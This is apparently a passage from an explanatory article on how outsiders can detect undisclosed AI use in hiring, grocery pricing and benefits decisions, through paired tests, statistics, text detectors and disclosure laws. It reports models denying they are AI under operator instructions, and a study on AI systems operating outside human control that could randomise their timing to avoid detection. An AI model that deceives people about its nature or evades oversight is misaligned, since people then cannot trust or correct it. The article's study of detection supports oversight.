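A tester could compare 20 employers that use one vendor's portal with 20 similar employers that don't, sending each employer 50 matched pairs of applications. Suppose an employment gap lowers the contact rate by six points in the first group and has no effect in the second. With a contact rate of about 24%, the standard error of the difference between the two effects is about 2.7 points, so the result would be just over two standard errors from zero. Evidence of that strength takes 4,000 applications, and the tester has to assume that the two groups of employers don't differ in other relevant ways.

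Even then, fixed rules could be the explanation. A vendor may give all its customers the same default setting, such as a warning about employment gaps longer than six months. Recruiters could also be responsible, because the same software shows them applications in the same layout. If the portal shows only the first ten lines of a CV, recruiters at all 20 companies will overlook the rest.

A tester could combine the two approaches. If the vendor's customers consistently preferred one of two equally polished versions of the same facts, and other employers didn't, a default rule would be an unlikely cause. The tester would still need to check that both versions looked the same on the recruiter's screen.

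### Biases typical of language models

A paired test could also look for a bias that language models have and most employers don't. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates. The candidates in each pair differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or white, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

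GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points, almost the same as the gap Kline and colleagues found among employers. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. Kline and colleagues could not rule out that all 108 companies in their study favoured white names at least slightly. An employer that clearly favoured Black names would therefore be unusual by the standards of 2019 to 2021, and more like one of the newer models.

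This clue is limited because an employer trying to recruit more Black staff could produce the same gap without AI. The gap also depends on the model, and the researchers detected none in GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026. A commercial product may use different instructions or hide names from the model.

The gaps are also small. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two candidates different answers in only 5.8% of pairs. In a test with 200 pairs, about 12 would differ, splitting roughly 8 to 4, which chance could easily produce. A tester would need about 1,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting its bias. For Gemma-4-31B, which favoured Black names by 0.67 points, they would need about 4,000. Both figures assume the model alone decides, and recruiters who make the final choice would add noise.

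Researchers who work inside companies know where AI is involved. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments in which candidates shortlisted with information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 points more often than candidates shortlisted from résumés. These experiments measure the benefit of a known system, so they don't show how to recognise an unknown one. There still seems to be no outside study that sends matched applications both to employers known to screen with AI and to similar employers known not to. Bommasani and colleagues note that studies that send fictitious applications cannot observe the decision process, so they cannot isolate the role of algorithms.

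### Instacart's hidden price tests

Outsiders can also hold the request constant and vary who makes it. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) did this for Instacart, a US grocery delivery platform. The think tank Groundwork Collaborative worked on it with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. In five sessions in September 2025, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items from the same store into their online baskets at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. The organisers received data from 437 people and kept 193 submissions after dropping incomplete or incorrect ones.

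Shoppers saw different prices for 74% of the items. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest difference was 23%. One store in Washington, D.C., had five prices for a dozen eggs, from $3.99 to $4.79. Basket totals varied by about 7% on average, and the same groceries from a Seattle store cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

Because everyone shopped at the same time, price changes during the day cannot explain the differences. At a store in Saint Paul, nearly all the shoppers fell into seven groups, and everyone within a group saw identical prices for every item. If Instacart had drawn each price separately, with three equally likely prices for 15 items, two shoppers would have matched on all 15 about once in 14 million comparisons. The groups therefore indicate that shoppers were assigned to price lists.

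Instacart confirmed that it ran price tests, which gave the investigators the ground truth that outsiders usually lack. It said it assigned customers at random, used no personal or demographic data, and ran the tests for only 10 retail partners. It also said most customers saw the standard price, which outsiders can't check without knowing which price was standard. The investigation covered two Target stores, but Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added its own charge, so Target wasn't responsible for the price differences.

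Gardner and Gedye (2026), in *Same Cart, Different Price*, call the sessions "controlled experiments". The organisers controlled the store, the time and the basket, but not the shoppers, who differed in age, income, device and much else. To test whether personal traits affected prices, they had to compare groups of volunteers afterwards, and they found no significant differences by age, race, gender, income or use of Instacart.

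That fits Instacart's account, but the sample was too small to rule out modest personalisation. If basket totals at each store had a standard deviation of $3, comparing two equal halves of the 193 shoppers would usually miss a difference of less than about 90 cents, or nearly 1% of a typical basket.

The baskets contain no evidence about AI, since a short program can assign customers at random to seven price lists. The reason to suspect AI is that Instacart bought the pricing company Eversight in 2022 and advertised its tools as a way to optimise prices with AI. An AI system may have chosen which prices to try, or analysed what people bought, but a shopper's basket would show neither. In its later statement, *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025), Groundwork Collaborative called the experiments "AI-powered", a description the screenshots alone would not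 support.

After the investigation appeared, Instacart said that the tests were "not dynamic pricing" and that its prices never changed in real time (CBS, 2025). It ended the programme on 22 December 2025 (Fortune, *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay*, 2025).

A true paired test of such a platform would use two accounts that differ in only one trait, such as whether the customer has ordered before. Instacart's tools let retailers aim offers at new or existing customers, so the two accounts might well see different prices. A fixed discount for first orders would be enough to explain the difference.

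## How far the combined evidence can be trusted

A single trace rarely identifies an AI system, so investigators usually combine several. Suppose the welfare charity examines a refusal that arrived within minutes, follows the same pattern as hundreds of others and consists of stock paragraphs. Suppose also that an AI system makes 10% of the office's decisions, and that its decisions are five times as likely as the others to arrive within minutes, four times as likely to follow a shared pattern and three times as likely to consist of stock paragraphs.

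If the traces are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Independence means that, among the AI system's decisions, fast ones are no more likely than slow ones to be uniform or full of boilerplate, and that the same is true among all other decisions. The combined ratio is then 5 × 4 × 3 = 60, which raises the odds that an AI system decided from 1:9 to 60:9, a probability of about 87%. Speed alone would raise the probability to 36%, and speed and uniformity together to 69%. At a base rate of 1%, all three traces would raise the probability only to 38%.

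### Explanations left out of the comparison

The 87% depends on what "any other decision" covers. Suppose the charity got its ratios by comparing the AI system's decisions with officers' decisions, and forgot about fixed rules, which produce all three traces as often as the AI system does. The ratio for AI over fixed rules is then 1 for each trace, and so is the product of the three ratios.

Suppose fixed rules make 20% of the decisions, officers 70% and the AI system 10%. If the traces are 60 times as likely under fixed rules or AI as under an officer, the weights become 1,200 for fixed rules, 70 for officers and 600 for the AI system. The probability that an officer decided falls to about 4%, but fixed rules are still twice as likely as AI, at 64% to 32%. *Using Bayesian networks to guide the assessment of new evidence* explains that a likelihood ratio alone validly measures the value of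 evidence only if the two explanations exclude each other and cover every possibility. Comparing only an AI system with an officer fails this condition because it leaves out fixed rules.

Evidence about who wrote a letter may also be weak evidence about who decided the case. Suppose a classifier is almost certain that a language model wrote a refusal letter. If the office has a model write 90% of the letters for AI decisions and 60% of those for officers' decisions, the likelihood ratio favoring an AI decision over an officer's is only 1.5.

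### When one cause produces several traces

*Statistics and probability for advocates* (Royal Statistical Society and Inns of Court College of Advocacy, 2019) describes two criminal cases in which experts multiplied probabilities that were not independent. In a Los Angeles robbery trial, a mathematician multiplied the frequencies of six features of the couple a witness had described, to get one couple in 12 million. The features included a man with a moustache and a Black man with a beard, but many men with beards also have moustaches. California's Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1968. In the 1999 trial of Sally Clark, who was accused of killing two of her sons, a paediatrician squared the chance of one cot death to get 1 in 73 million for two. But brothers share genes and a home, so a second cot death can be more likely after a first.

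Bulk processing can link the traces in the same way in a benefits office without fixed rules. Suppose the AI system's decisions always show speed, uniformity and boilerplate, while speed appears in 20% of officers' decisions, uniformity in 25% and boilerplate in 33%. This gives the same ratios of 5, 4 and 3. If the traces were independent, one in 60 officers' decisions would show all three. But suppose officers handle 20% of claims by selecting a group and clicking "refuse", and these refusals are always fast, uniform and full of boilerplate. Then 20% of officers' decisions show all three traces, so the combined ratio is 5 instead of 60, the same as for speed alone, and the probability of an AI decision is 36%.

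Ignoring dependence can also make evidence look too weak. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) includes an example about whether DNA came from someone of Samoan origin. Multiplying the ratios for six genetic markers gives less than 200, while a calculation that allows for the links between them gives 302. The markers are linked because the comparison population mixes groups with different DNA.

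The other decisions in a benefits office are a mixture too. Suppose half come from fixed rules, which are fast 90% of the time but produce a letter discussing the claimant's circumstances only 2% of the time. The other half come from officers, who are fast 5% of the time and write such letters 80% of the time. The AI system is fast 90% of the time and writes such letters 80% of the time. A fast decision is then 1.9 times as likely from the AI system as from the mixture, and a detailed letter about 2 times as likely, which multiply to 3.7. But fixed rules rarely produce detailed letters and officers are rarely fast, so the two together are about 25 times as likely from the AI system. A fast, detailed letter is therefore better evidence of AI involvement than a fast, formulaic one. If the office has a language model write up its fixed-rule refusals, and 80% of those letters are detailed, the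 ratio for a fast, detailed letter falls to about 2.

Investigators can also go wrong by running many tests and counting any positive result. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, trained 23 detectors, one for each of 23 language models, and set each to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. Together, the detectors flagged 11.9%. The total would have been about 21% if their errors were independent and 1% if they were identical, so their errors partly overlapped. For the same reason, two detectors that agree about a letter do not provide two independent pieces of evidence.

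A Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects, can help keep track of such links. *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) recommends these networks for related items of evidence. The charity would draw arrows from "bulk processing" to all three traces and estimate how often each trace occurs with and without it. In *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, Meester (2019) agrees that Bayesian reasoning helps people avoid false dichotomies and notice dependence they might otherwise neglect, but argues that nobody can put credible numbers on a whole case. The charity has the same problem because it doesn't know how often the office processes claims in bulk. It can still use the diagram to find out which missing number matters most.

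### The limit on any detector

Even an investigator who knew every probability could not always tell AI decisions from human ones, because the two may look alike. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) calculated how much this similarity limits any detector.

A detector gives each text a score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of AI text caught against the share of human text wrongly flagged at each threshold. The area under it, or AUROC, is the probability that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

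The limit depends on how far apart AI and human output are, measured by the total variation distance (TV).

1. However a detector works, the share of AI text it flags can exceed the share of human text it flags by at most TV.
2. So the curve can never rise more than TV above the diagonal line that represents guessing, and it can never rise above 1.
3. The area that this puts out of reach is a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so its size is (1 − TV)² ÷ 2.
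4. Subtracting the triangle from the whole square, which has an area of 1, gives the limit:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and AI text is 0.2, no detector can achieve an AUROC above 0.68. Catching 90% of AI text while wrongly flagging 1% of human text requires a TV of at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues expected language models to write more like people as they improved, which would lower the TV and make detection harder. So far, this has not happened for text written entirely by a model. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested the classifier Pangram 4.1 and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon. Each caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 human-written English texts, and Gemini flagged one. By the first step of the argument,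 the TV between these two collections must be at least about 0.97, so the limit hardly restricts detection for them.

A detector can perform far below the limit. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors caught over 99% of the abstracts rewritten by one generation of models. When trained only on text from the same company's earlier models, they caught 3.8% of the abstracts rewritten by the next generation. Detectors trained on the new model's output caught nearly all of them. The new model's text was easy to distinguish from human writing, but the older detectors had learned differences that did not carry over to it.

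The limit may matter more for particular writers. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, points out that a university assessing one essay usually doesn't know how that student writes. If 10% of students write in a style within a TV of 0.05 of a model's, a detector that catches 80% of AI essays must wrongly flag at least 7.5% of human ones on average (10% × (0.80 − 0.05)). Garland's illustrative numbers can't describe the texts Desai and colleagues used. With one false flag in 9,687 and 97% of AI texts caught, the same formula implies that at most about one human text in 9,000 came from a writer whose style was that close to a model's.

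But those texts averaged 751 words and included essays, news and fiction. None of these studies tested refusal letters. Garland expects people and models to differ less on tightly specified tasks, and writing a benefits refusal is one.

The limit also applies to evidence other than text, where it can be severe. Suppose an AI system refuses 40% of comparable claims and officers refuse 35%. The total variation distance between their decisions is 0.05, so someone who sees only whether a claim succeeded can't tell the two apart with an AUROC above 0.55.

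The investigator can sometimes improve on this by observing something else. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) shows that the best strategy for choosing each question after seeing the previous answer is at least as good as the best fixed list of questions, and may be much better. Pasquini and colleagues used this idea to design decoy services that make different models give different answers. Nadia can't question the office in this way, but she can compare notes with other claimants.

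### Many decisions instead of one

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied to Sadasivan and colleagues that a low limit for one text does not make detection impossible. If all the texts from a social media account come from the same source, an investigator can judge them together. As long as the AI and human sources differ at all, the TV between a collection of AI texts and a collection of human texts approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of texts needed grows roughly as 1/TV², where TV is the value for one text, so halving it means collecting about four times as many.

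In the benefits example, 1/0.05² is 400. Among 400 decisions, an AI system would refuse about 160 and officers about 140. An investigator who attributes a batch to AI if it contains at least 150 refusals will be wrong about 15% of the time, whether the batch came from AI or officers. With 1,600 decisions and a threshold of 600, the error falls to about 2%.

The estimate of 1/TV² applies to unfavourable cases like this one, in which both sources often produce both outcomes. An investigator needs far fewer samples if only one source ever produces a certain trace. Suppose a model leaves a chatbot phrase in 5% of its letters and officers never write one. The TV is also 0.05, but checking 60 of the model's letters gives a 95% chance of finding at least one such phrase.

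Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real text, where the AUROC of a simple classifier rose from 73% with one passage to 97% with two. If the scores followed bell curves, two equally informative passages would give only about 81%, so some of the gain probably came from how the researchers trained the classifier on pairs.

The calculation for 1,600 decisions assumes that the samples are independent and that a single source made all the decisions. Both assumptions are likely to be false for an office. An investigator may learn little more from 50 refusals in one bulk action than from a single refusal. If an AI system makes only 30% of the decisions, the TV between this office and one staffed entirely by officers falls from 0.05 to 0.015, and the investigator needs about 4,400 decisions instead of 400.

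With enough decisions from an office, the investigator can conclude that officers don't make all of them and can estimate how many the AI system makes. But having more decisions doesn't make it easier to tell which refusals came from the AI system. The AUROC for individual refusals is still at most 0.55, so a finding about a particular claimant would be little better than a guess.

Even a very large sample doesn't correct a wrong baseline. If a new policy raised the officers' own refusal rate from 35% to 40%, the increase would look like the effect of an AI system, just as wording from a new template can look like AI writing.

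### The kinds of evidence compared

| Evidence | What it can establish | Known error rate | Strongest rival explanation | Ease of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision times | That nobody examined the case at length | None measured for hidden AI | Fixed rules or a bulk action by a person | Easy: delay the answers |
| Regular patterns | That a stable rule, or a sudden change in method, lies behind many decisions | None measured; chance alone might flag about 16% of German petrol stations in the three-marker test | Fixed rules, or staff following a policy | Moderate: vary the outcomes, at some cost |
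| Wording of many texts | Roughly what share a language model helped to write | 2.5% estimated for press releases with no AI text | New templates, or people imitating chatbots | Moderate: edit the text or change models |
| Wording of one text | That a language model wrote or reworked it | 0 to 1 false flags in 9,687 texts for the best detectors that Desai and colleagues tested; under 4% of disguised AI text caught in another test | A person decided and a model wrote the letter | Easy: disguise the text or use a template |
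| Planted markers | That a language model processed the document | About a 1 in 10,000 chance of any coincidental match at ICML; most AI use missed | A person used a model only to read or draft | Easy: remove hidden text or send no free text |
| Repeated submissions | Whether answers vary when the facts do not | None measured for hidden AI | Consistent officers, a fixed rule or a stored answer | Easy if the operator spots duplicates |
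| Paired tests | That a chosen feature affects outcomes | Set by the tester for the feature's effect; none measured for AI | Human prejudice or a fixed rule | Hard, unless the operator recognises the test |

The research on error rates is uneven. The lowest rates are for evidence from wording and planted markers, which mainly shows that a language model handled some text. The evidence that bears more directly on decisions has no measured error rate for detecting AI. Researchers also tend to measure false alarms better than misses, because old documents supply plenty of text known to be human. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* could not estimate how many AI-written essays its detectors missed, because the researchers did not know which applicants had used AI.

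In a related field, *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examined how people could use openly available information, including some of the same kinds of evidence, to detect AI systems operating outside human control. Three experts assessed how well behaviour distinguishes such a system from a person misusing AI.

All three experts considered output patterns the most reliable, and the study rated them "high". The experts meant output out of proportion to the task, such as disguising an entire codebase when a person would have disguised one function. The study rated decision-making patterns "medium". The experts thought individual steps look much the same whether a person or an AI directs them, but differences can appear over a whole attack. Timing came last, rated "low", because a capable system can randomise its delays or act only during office hours. One expert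 added that a system without a deadline might work at a human pace without trying to deceive anyone.

The low rating for timing makes sense, since employers can already delay rejections. The high rating for output is harder to apply, because an office that sends template letters shows outsiders very little output. A detailed four-page analysis of a £12 overpayment would be a comparable sign, but it would be evidence only of who wrote the analysis. The ratings are also three people's judgements about a kind of attack that had no confirmed examples, and the study presents them as provisional.

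### AI proposals with human sign-off

Suppose a model proposes to refuse Nadia's claim and an officer approves the refusal. The same software writes the same letter and sends it in the same overnight mailing whether the officer read the claim for twenty minutes or never opened the file.

If every trace is equally likely with and without a real review, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0 and no detector can have an AUROC above 0.5. Collecting more cases doesn't help, because no number of samples can distinguish two identical distributions.

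Careful review and automatic approval lead to different outcomes only when a careful officer would have overruled the model. Suppose the model's proposals are wrong in 5% of cases, and careful officers correct four out of five of these errors. An office that reviews carefully will make mistakes in 1% of cases, and one that approves everything in 5%. If the charity obtained the files behind 200 randomly chosen decisions, it would expect about two mistakes from the first office and ten from the second. Ten mistakes would be good evidence against careful review, provided the charity already knew that a model made the proposals and how often it erred. Without that knowledge, ten mistakes could equally come from officers who work without AI and get 5% of cases wrong. Even with it, the charity couldn't tell which files an officer had opened.

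This evidence gets weaker as the model improves. If the model's proposals are wrong in only 0.5% of cases, then in 200 decisions the charity would expect one mistake without review and about 0.2 with careful review. An office could stop reviewing cases and its decisions would look almost the same.

Bollinger and colleagues suggest that offices may drift in this direction. They found that as AI agents prove useful, operators check their output less critically and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. In their view, detecting this requires watching how people respond to the system as well as what the system does. An officer who opened every file in January might be approving whole lists by June, while claimants still receive the same letters.

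A finished document doesn't preserve this kind of history. Readers know how Schnell wrote his article because he recorded the process. The article went back and forth between him and several AI models, which proposed structures, drafted passages and criticised the result, while he rewrote most sections and made the final decisions. In an office, the equivalent record would contain the model's proposal, whether the officer opened the file and for how long, and how often officers disagreed with the model. Cigna's 1.2-second average came from internal documents of this sort.

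## What this means for monitoring undisclosed AI use

Organisations rarely release records like Cigna's unless a court or regulator makes them. Some lawmakers have tried the simpler approach of requiring anyone who uses AI in a decision to say so, as New York City has done with hiring software since 2023. If everyone complied, nobody would need to detect AI use by studying time stamps or hiding the word "saffron" in a housing claim.

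### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the tool must have had a bias audit within the past year, and the employer must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

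The department's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people had reached. The law therefore covers an employer that gives a score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, but not a competitor that uses the same software with the weights reversed, and neither has to publish its weights.

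For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for the required audit reports and notices in the autumn of 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both.

An employer with nothing on its website may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have kept its audit private, emailed the notice to applicants (the students did not apply), or posted the documents where the students missed them. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which outsiders can't count a missing document as a violation because they don't know whether the law applied.

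Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit, but the search could not establish how many used a covered tool. Compliance was perfect if only those 14 did, and about 10% if half of the 267 did. A missing audit is also weak evidence about any one employer. If 40% of employers use a covered tool and a tenth of those post an audit, finding no audit lowers the probability that an employer uses a covered tool only from 40% to 37.5%.

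The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which may be true. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York jobs.

The audits that employers did publish looked suspiciously good. An impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, and only nine of the 386 published ratios fell below 0.8, which US regulators treat as a warning sign. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market would fail that standard, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Those clients had reason to withhold a bad result, because it could help someone sue them for discrimination.

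#### How the city checked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies' bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. One company can have several problems, so this count doesn't give a violation rate. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned the quality and methods of the audits, the independence of the auditors and public posting. Their firm advises employers on such audits, which gives it an interest in stricter enforcement.

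All 32 companies were listed because publications from Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had reported that they posted audits. The comparison therefore shows that the department checked disclosed tools badly. Reviewing those companies could not reveal an employer that used a tool without disclosing it, although the Comptroller's staff separately searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for leads.

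The department relied mostly on complaints to find undisclosed tools. The audit found that 75% of test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department, and one operator told a caller to complain to the employer. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that her department had received few complaints, had no special expertise in AI, and had been given no new resources to fill the gap. Better call routing would help only a little, because an applicant who never receives a notice has no reason to think there is anything to complain about.

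The department replied to the audit that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it had no process for finding violations without complaints, which were rare, so it would have seen none even if non-compliance were widespread. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to create such a process or to study why complaints were rare.

This approach may be changing. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget for the department, a new Research and Analytics Division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who can issue subpoenas and has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. According to *Null Compliance*, Local Law 144 gives the department no proactive investigatory powers, so the subpoena power presumably comes from the department's general authority. The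 department could use a subpoena to ask an employer how much weight it gives a tool's score, which the students had no way to learn.

The city has a similar problem with its own agencies. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on them to disclose their AI tools. A city spokesperson pointed to a record number of tools in the March 2026 report, but that could mean either that agencies are using more tools or that they are disclosing more of the ones they use.

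### Counting AI text in newspapers

Newspapers are much easier to monitor than employers, because they publish what they produce. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers put online between June and September 2025. They ran every article through the AI detector Pangram, whose developers helped write the study. It labelled 5.2% AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, or 9.1% in total, which is about 17,000 articles.

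False alarms can't explain a figure that high. An outside test found that Pangram had a false positive rate of 0.08%, which would produce about 150 wrong flags across the collection. GPTZero, a competing detector with a stricter standard for AI text, agreed with 78.4% of Pangram's AI labels in a sample of 500. If it agreed at the same rate across all flagged articles, the total would still be about 7%.

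The researchers then read 200 of the flagged articles and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. With a sample of that size, the true disclosure rate among flagged articles is probably between 2% and 7%. Of the 200 outlets sampled, 186 had no public AI policy to break, 12 had a policy allowing AI, and two banned it.

This kind of monitoring is most useful for comparisons. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. The rate was above 15% at the chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, and below 1% at Hearst. An error rate of a fraction of a percent can't produce gaps this large, though a chain that runs many automated weather reports will have a higher rate.

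Russell and colleagues warn readers against treating the results as rankings or as accusations against individual journalists. The warning is sensible because a "mixed" label doesn't show what the model did. But they also chart AI use by named owner, and readers will rank the owners anyway. Anyone who copies the method has to decide how small a group to name, since a percentage based on a chain's thousands of articles is much more reliable than one based on a reporter's 12.

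A welfare charity could not simply repeat the exercise on benefits letters, because each letter goes to one person and the charity would see only those that claimants chose to send in. The result also would not show who or what had decided the claims.

### Duties to disclose

Several other laws are meant to replace inference with a notice or a right to ask, but none covers every decision that involves an AI system.

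| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What people should learn | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | In force since July 2023 | That a tool weighs heavily in hiring or promotion | Tools that the employer considers out of scope |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, AI amendments | In force since January 2026, with detailed rules postponed | That an employer uses AI in employment decisions | The tool's role, unless the final rules require it |
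| Connecticut, SB5 | Applies from October 2027 | The tool's name and purpose, and the data it uses | The main reasons for a rejection |
| EU data protection law, Article 22 and related rights | In force since 2018 | That a decision was solely automated, and its logic | AI that advises a person who really decides |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Due to apply from August 2026 | That a chatbot is AI, and that some published content is | How an organisation decided a case |
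| EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 86 | December 2027, under the postponement that Parliament backed | That a high-risk system took part, and its role | Systems classed as not high-risk |

#### The EU AI Act

Article 26 comes closest to what Nadia would need if she lived in the EU. It requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk AI system makes or helps make decisions about them. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system in the workplace. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by such a decision can demand an explanation of the system's role. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and public benefits.

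These duties were due to start in August 2026, but Montgomery reports that the European Parliament voted on 16 June to postpone those for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, so it will probably have little effect before then.

Even after that, a developer can conclude that a listed system is not high-risk if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people. So, as in New York, an outsider who receives no notice won't know whether the organisation broke the rule or the rule didn't apply.

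Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It requires developers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. It also requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Many of the flagged newspaper articles might qualify for that exception. The publishing rule doesn't cover a refusal letter to one claimant, because the letter isn't published.

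#### Solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Related articles entitle them to know that such decisions are being made and to receive meaningful information about the logic involved. If officers approve a system's proposals, their office may argue that these rights don't apply, and outsiders usually can't check whether the officers read the files.

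Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have narrowed this loophole. In the SCHUFA case (2023), a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank can't avoid the rule just by having an employee pass on the agency's assessment, but a rejected borrower still has to find out how heavily the bank relied on it.

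The Dun & Bradstreet case (2025) began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure actually applied, and that handing over a formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. A paired test tries to find this out without asking the company. An office required to explain its decision could still invent a reason that fits one person, so claimants would need to compare their explanations.

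#### US states

Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes the regulation of AI in employment as a patchwork. Illinois has made it a civil rights violation to fail to notify employees that AI is in use for covered employment purposes, but left the timing and content of the notice to its human rights department, which had postponed its rulemaking as of June 2026. Illinois employers therefore must give notice without detailed instructions on how to do it.

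Connecticut's law will require more precise notices, including the tool's trade name, so an applicant like Derek Mobley would know which vendor to ask about. The duty applies when a tool's output is a substantial factor in the decision, so the employer's own account of the tool's role matters again. Lawmakers dropped a requirement to state the core reasons for a rejection. Connecticut also lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing in discrimination claims. That gives employers some reason to test their tools, whereas New York's publication rule gives them a reason to hide bad results.

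### Asking the system itself

When an applicant is chatting with an assistant, the simplest test is to ask whether it is an AI. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) propose that developers train models to answer truthfully in every setting. A model could still play a customer service agent called Jane, or even a user's girlfriend, but it would have to say it was an AI when someone sincerely asked whether it was human.

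The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six models in text conversations. They asked the question in 20 ways under 35 sets of operator instructions and repeated each combination ten times, for 7,000 answers per model. Another model sorted the answers, and evasive ones counted as failures to disclose.

Most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time when given an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant. An instruction to be a 20-year-old woman called Jane cut the rate to under 50% for most of them. When the operator told the models not to reveal that they were AI, every model disclosed it in fewer than 1.5% of cases. Adding a line that told them always to disclose when asked raised the rate, but it stayed below 25%.

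If an agent says "yes" when asked whether it is an AI, that is strong evidence that it is, because few human agents would claim to be software. The strength of a "no" as evidence depends on the operator. If a persona makes the model conceal its identity half the time, a denial halves the odds that the applicant is talking to an AI. If the operator has ordered concealment, a denial barely changes those odds.

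Gausen and colleagues argue that honesty built into a model would persist wherever an operator installed it, whereas an operator can delete a label on a website. The models they tested fell far short of this, since one sentence of instructions was enough to stop them disclosing that they were AI. The test covered only single questions in English, and the models included GPT-4o from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The researchers suggest remedies such as training models to resist instructions to conceal that they are AI and adding filters that detect identity questions. They considered a standard code phrase that would always trigger disclosure, but rejected it because inexperienced users wouldn't know it and dishonest operators would know what to train away.

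None of this would help Nadia with an emailed refusal, because there is nobody to ask. A chat assistant that admits to being an AI may have no part in deciding who gets the job.

### What testers may do

Testers who can't question a system directly must send it test cases, which often means inventing people. Most websites forbid fake accounts in their terms of service. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a US court held that academics who wanted to test job websites for discrimination would not be committing a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, by breaking such terms. Kim and Eisler (2026) write in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) also supports testers, because it limits liability for exceeding authorised access to people who obtain information that is off limits to them.

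Those rulings remove one criminal risk, but a website can still close a tester's accounts or sue for breach of contract. The rulings also don't protect someone who sends a benefits office an invented claim with forged payslips.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Researchers can use Article 40 to study content moderation, but it doesn't cover an employer's hiring software, an insurer or a benefits office.

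#### Kim and Eisler's argument

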